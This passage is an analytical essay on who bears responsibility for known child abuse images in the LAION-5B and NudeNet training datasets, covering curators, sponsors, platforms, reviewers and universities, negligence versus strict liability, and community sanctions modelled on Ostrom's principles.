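In its 2024 statement, LAION says that its datasets contain only links and metadata and that it "is not responsible for the content that can be accessed via the links". This is partly fair, since the owner of a website can take a picture down for everyone, while LAION can only remove its link to it. LAION also found it worrying that about 1,000 links to abuse images already known to hotlines still worked more than a year after it had built the dataset, and it called on police to do more against the domains that host them. The people who uploaded those images or left them online did more direct harm than LAION.

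But while LAION was building the dataset, its software downloaded every picture, not just the link. That download is why Kneschke could sue, and the software could have checked each picture against a hotline's list before discarding it.

LAION also treated the links themselves as dangerous when it disguised which ones it had deleted from the repaired dataset. That was the right decision, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that a link is harmless. Search engines publish links too, but they can remove one for all their users at once, which LAION can't do because people keep their own copies of its table.

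LAION's second defence, that a nonprofit with limited resources can't clean up the public web alone, is weak for images that hotlines had already catalogued, since LAION later matched them. C3P might have refused to give its hashes to an unknown group of volunteers in 2021, but LAION does not seem to have asked.

LAION also says it warned users. It "strongly" advises against using the repaired dataset in industry and asks people who download it to accept the data for research purposes. Yet it released the table under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use, as did the original's licence. CommonPool's curators did the same. Hong and colleagues found people on CommonPool's GitHub page who mentioned downloading the dataset for a company.

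An open licence helps research because anyone can repeat an experiment without negotiating. LAION's licence also covers only the table, so a commercial ban might be hard to enforce against someone who uses the pictures. Still, a curator who believes a dataset is unfit for products can write that into the terms of access. If the licence permits the use that the curator warns against, the warning mostly protects the curator's reputation.

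The critics' best argument is that a curator who removes a bad entry before release only has to do it once. After release, every user who wants a clean copy has to remove it themselves, and many never will.

### Four tests applied to LAION-5B

The curator is best placed to prevent a fault in a dataset, but others can share responsibility for it. Four questions help to divide that responsibility: who could have known about the fault, who could have acted, who gained from the dataset, and who can pay for a remedy.

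| Party | Could have known | Could have acted | Gained | Can pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION | Yes, from questions raised in 2021 | Most easily, during the crawl | Reputation and donated computing | Very little |
| Hugging Face | Yes, from a report on its site in August 2022 | By restricting access or pressing LAION to consult a hotline | A popular dataset on its platform | Yes |
| Stability AI | Yes, as sponsor and early user | By setting conditions as a sponsor and filtering its training data | A commercial product | More than LAION |
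| Runway | Yes, at the latest from December 2023 | By withdrawing Stable Diffusion 1.5 sooner | Recognition for a widely used model | More than LAION |

LAION does worst on the first two tests because it had early warning and the best opportunity to act. But it earned little or nothing from LAION-5B directly, and a victim who won damages against it might never collect them.

Model developers could have protected themselves with the explicit-content scores that LAION had included in the dataset from the start. When LAION matched the dataset against the hotlines' hashes, the overwhelming majority of the abuse images it found had scored above 0.99. A developer who dropped every entry above 0.45 would have removed nearly all the known abuse images and lost only about 3% of the entries, without a hash list or special legal permission. Developers didn't know about this pattern in 2022, but they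 had an obvious reason to leave explicit pictures out of the training data for a general-purpose image generator.

Stability AI says that it trained on a filtered subset and that Runway released version 1.5. Even if both claims are true, Stability also sponsored the dataset, and sponsors have the most influence before the work is finished. Stability could have made its support conditional on LAION consulting a hotline, at almost no cost. Sponsors that plan to use a dataset themselves have the strongest reason to set such conditions, because its faults will affect what they build.

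Runway's responsibility is clearest after Stanford's report. The company kept version 1.5 on Hugging Face for another eight months, even though the problem was already known.

Hugging Face could not lawfully have inspected suspected abuse images one by one, and a platform can't study every dataset its users upload. But Hugging Face had sponsored LAION-5B, which set it apart from ordinary uploads. LAION's engineers were responsible for answering the 2022 report about an entry in the dataset, but Hugging Face could have noticed that nobody had replied for seven months.

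Academic reviewers also had a chance to intervene. LAION submitted its paper to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. According to Gupta, reviewers raised severe ethical concerns about harmful and copyrighted material. The ethics reviewers recommended acceptance anyway, partly because LAION would share the dataset elsewhere if the conference refused. The paper then won the award for the best datasets and benchmarks paper. A refusal would not have stopped the release, but the reviewers could have made acceptance conditional on a hotline checking the dataset, and LAION would have had good reason to agree.

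Ability to pay is a poor reason to blame anyone who does not meet the other tests for responsibility, but it is a better guide to how those who share the blame should divide the cost. On that basis, LAION should answer for what it published, while the companies that profited from the dataset should bear most of the expense of repairing it and helping the victims.

### NudeNet, where nobody asked

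Whoever compiled NudeNet could have foreseen abuse images more easily than LAION could, because they deliberately collected explicit pictures without being able to verify anyone's age. The dataset was also small enough to check in full.

Academic Torrents only distributed NudeNet, which the Canadian Centre for Child Protection calls "user-generated". A site that shares other people's files can't be expected to know what is in each one, but a large collection of scraped nude pictures is an exception because its description alone shows the risk. The site could have asked the uploader whether anyone had screened it. It is responsible mainly for the six years before it received the removal notice.

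Universities had the money, lawyers and authority to ask questions. Of the 50 academic works the Centre reviewed, 13 used the pictures. If those 50 were typical, about 65 of all 250 works used them, or between 35 and 95 allowing for sampling error. Dozens of research groups may therefore have had abuse images on their computers.

Ethics boards exist to protect the people research affects, but American rules exempt much research on publicly available data from full review, on the assumption that using public information adds little risk. That assumption is wrong when the information includes pictures of a crime against a child. The researchers who downloaded the pictures were also partly responsible.

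Lloyd Richardson, the Centre's director of technology, calls the appearance of known abuse images in such datasets "largely preventable". That is true of NudeNet, because the compiler, the website and the universities could each have had the images checked. But each could also assume that someone else had done it.

### Strict liability or reasonable care

Gupta proposes strict liability for releasing web-scale data that nobody has vetted. Under strict liability, a victim need not prove that the publisher was careless. Under the ordinary law of negligence, the victim must. The American judge Learned Hand put the negligence test as a formula in 1947. Someone is careless if

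*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it and *L* is the size of the loss. For known abuse images in LAION-5B, *B* was modest, because the hash lists were free and software did the matching. *P* was close to 1 in so large a crawl, and *L* was serious. LAION would probably fail this test, so a victim would not need strict liability to argue that it had been careless.

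Strict liability would make the biggest difference for photographs that no hotline had catalogued, if a court did not accept hash matching as sufficient vetting. LAION could not have found all of these photographs, however careful it was. Supporters of strict liability might answer that a publisher who can't make a dataset safe should not release it, and that victims should not bear the harm from an open research project.

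The stronger objection is that Gupta's rule applies only to released datasets. A company that scraped the same pictures and kept them private would escape it, even though outsiders could not find the abuse images in its data. Gupta thinks that datasets larger than LAION-5B almost certainly contain some. Lawmakers could instead require everyone who trains on scraped pictures to check them against hotlines' lists of known abuse images, and protect curators from liability for what a proper check misses. Enforcing this would still require someone to sue, and an informal project like BigScience may have no one who fits that role.

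### Monitoring and sanctions in a data commons

Courts act slowly and usually after the harm is done. Garrido-Merchán argues that communities can also govern shared AI resources themselves, following Ostrom's principles. Two of these principles bear directly on responsibility. Monitors should be users of the resource or answer to its users, and penalties for breaking the rules should start small and grow with the seriousness of the offence.

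Most community-built datasets have some monitoring, mainly by outside auditors, but almost no penalties between a request and a lawsuit. Applying Ostrom's principle to a dataset like Re-LAION-5B might produce a scale of penalties like this one.

| Breach | Response | Who could apply it |
|---|---|---|
| A user keeps entries that the curator has withdrawn | A reminder with a deadline | The curator |
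| The user ignores the reminder | No access to later releases | The curator, through the distribution platform |
| Someone republishes the withdrawn entries | Removal of the copy and a public notice | The distribution platform |
| A laboratory knowingly trains on a withdrawn dataset | Rejection of its papers or loss of computing grants | Conferences and funders |
| A curator repeatedly ignores credible reports | Suspension of the dataset | The distribution platform and funders |

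Some means of enforcement exist. Re-LAION-5B's users must state their affiliation, so LAION knows whom to send reminders to. Garrido-Merchán notes that technical measures such as restricted access can enforce rules as effectively as licences. Conferences already reject papers for other kinds of misconduct.

The milder penalties work only on people who still want something from the community. A company that has a complete copy of LAION-5B and doesn't want later releases loses nothing if LAION bars it. Monitors also need to know what developers trained on, and most developers don't disclose it in detail. The summaries that the AI Act requires should help, at least for models on the European market.

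Such a scheme would give Hugging Face an awkward amount of power. It hosts most of these datasets, sponsored LAION-5B and coordinated BigScience, so it would often be judging its own partners. A panel of curators, researchers and child safety organisations could decide on suspensions instead, and Hugging Face could carry them out.

The fishers Ostrom studied had a reason to watch one another because overfishing hurt them all. People who use a training dataset are rarely harmed by the private photographs in it. The wedding guest who appears in one of those photographs is harmed, but she is not a user, so monitors who answered only to users could ignore her. Ostrom's principles require that the people affected have a say in the rules, which here would mean giving data subjects, or organisations that represent them, seats on the panel.
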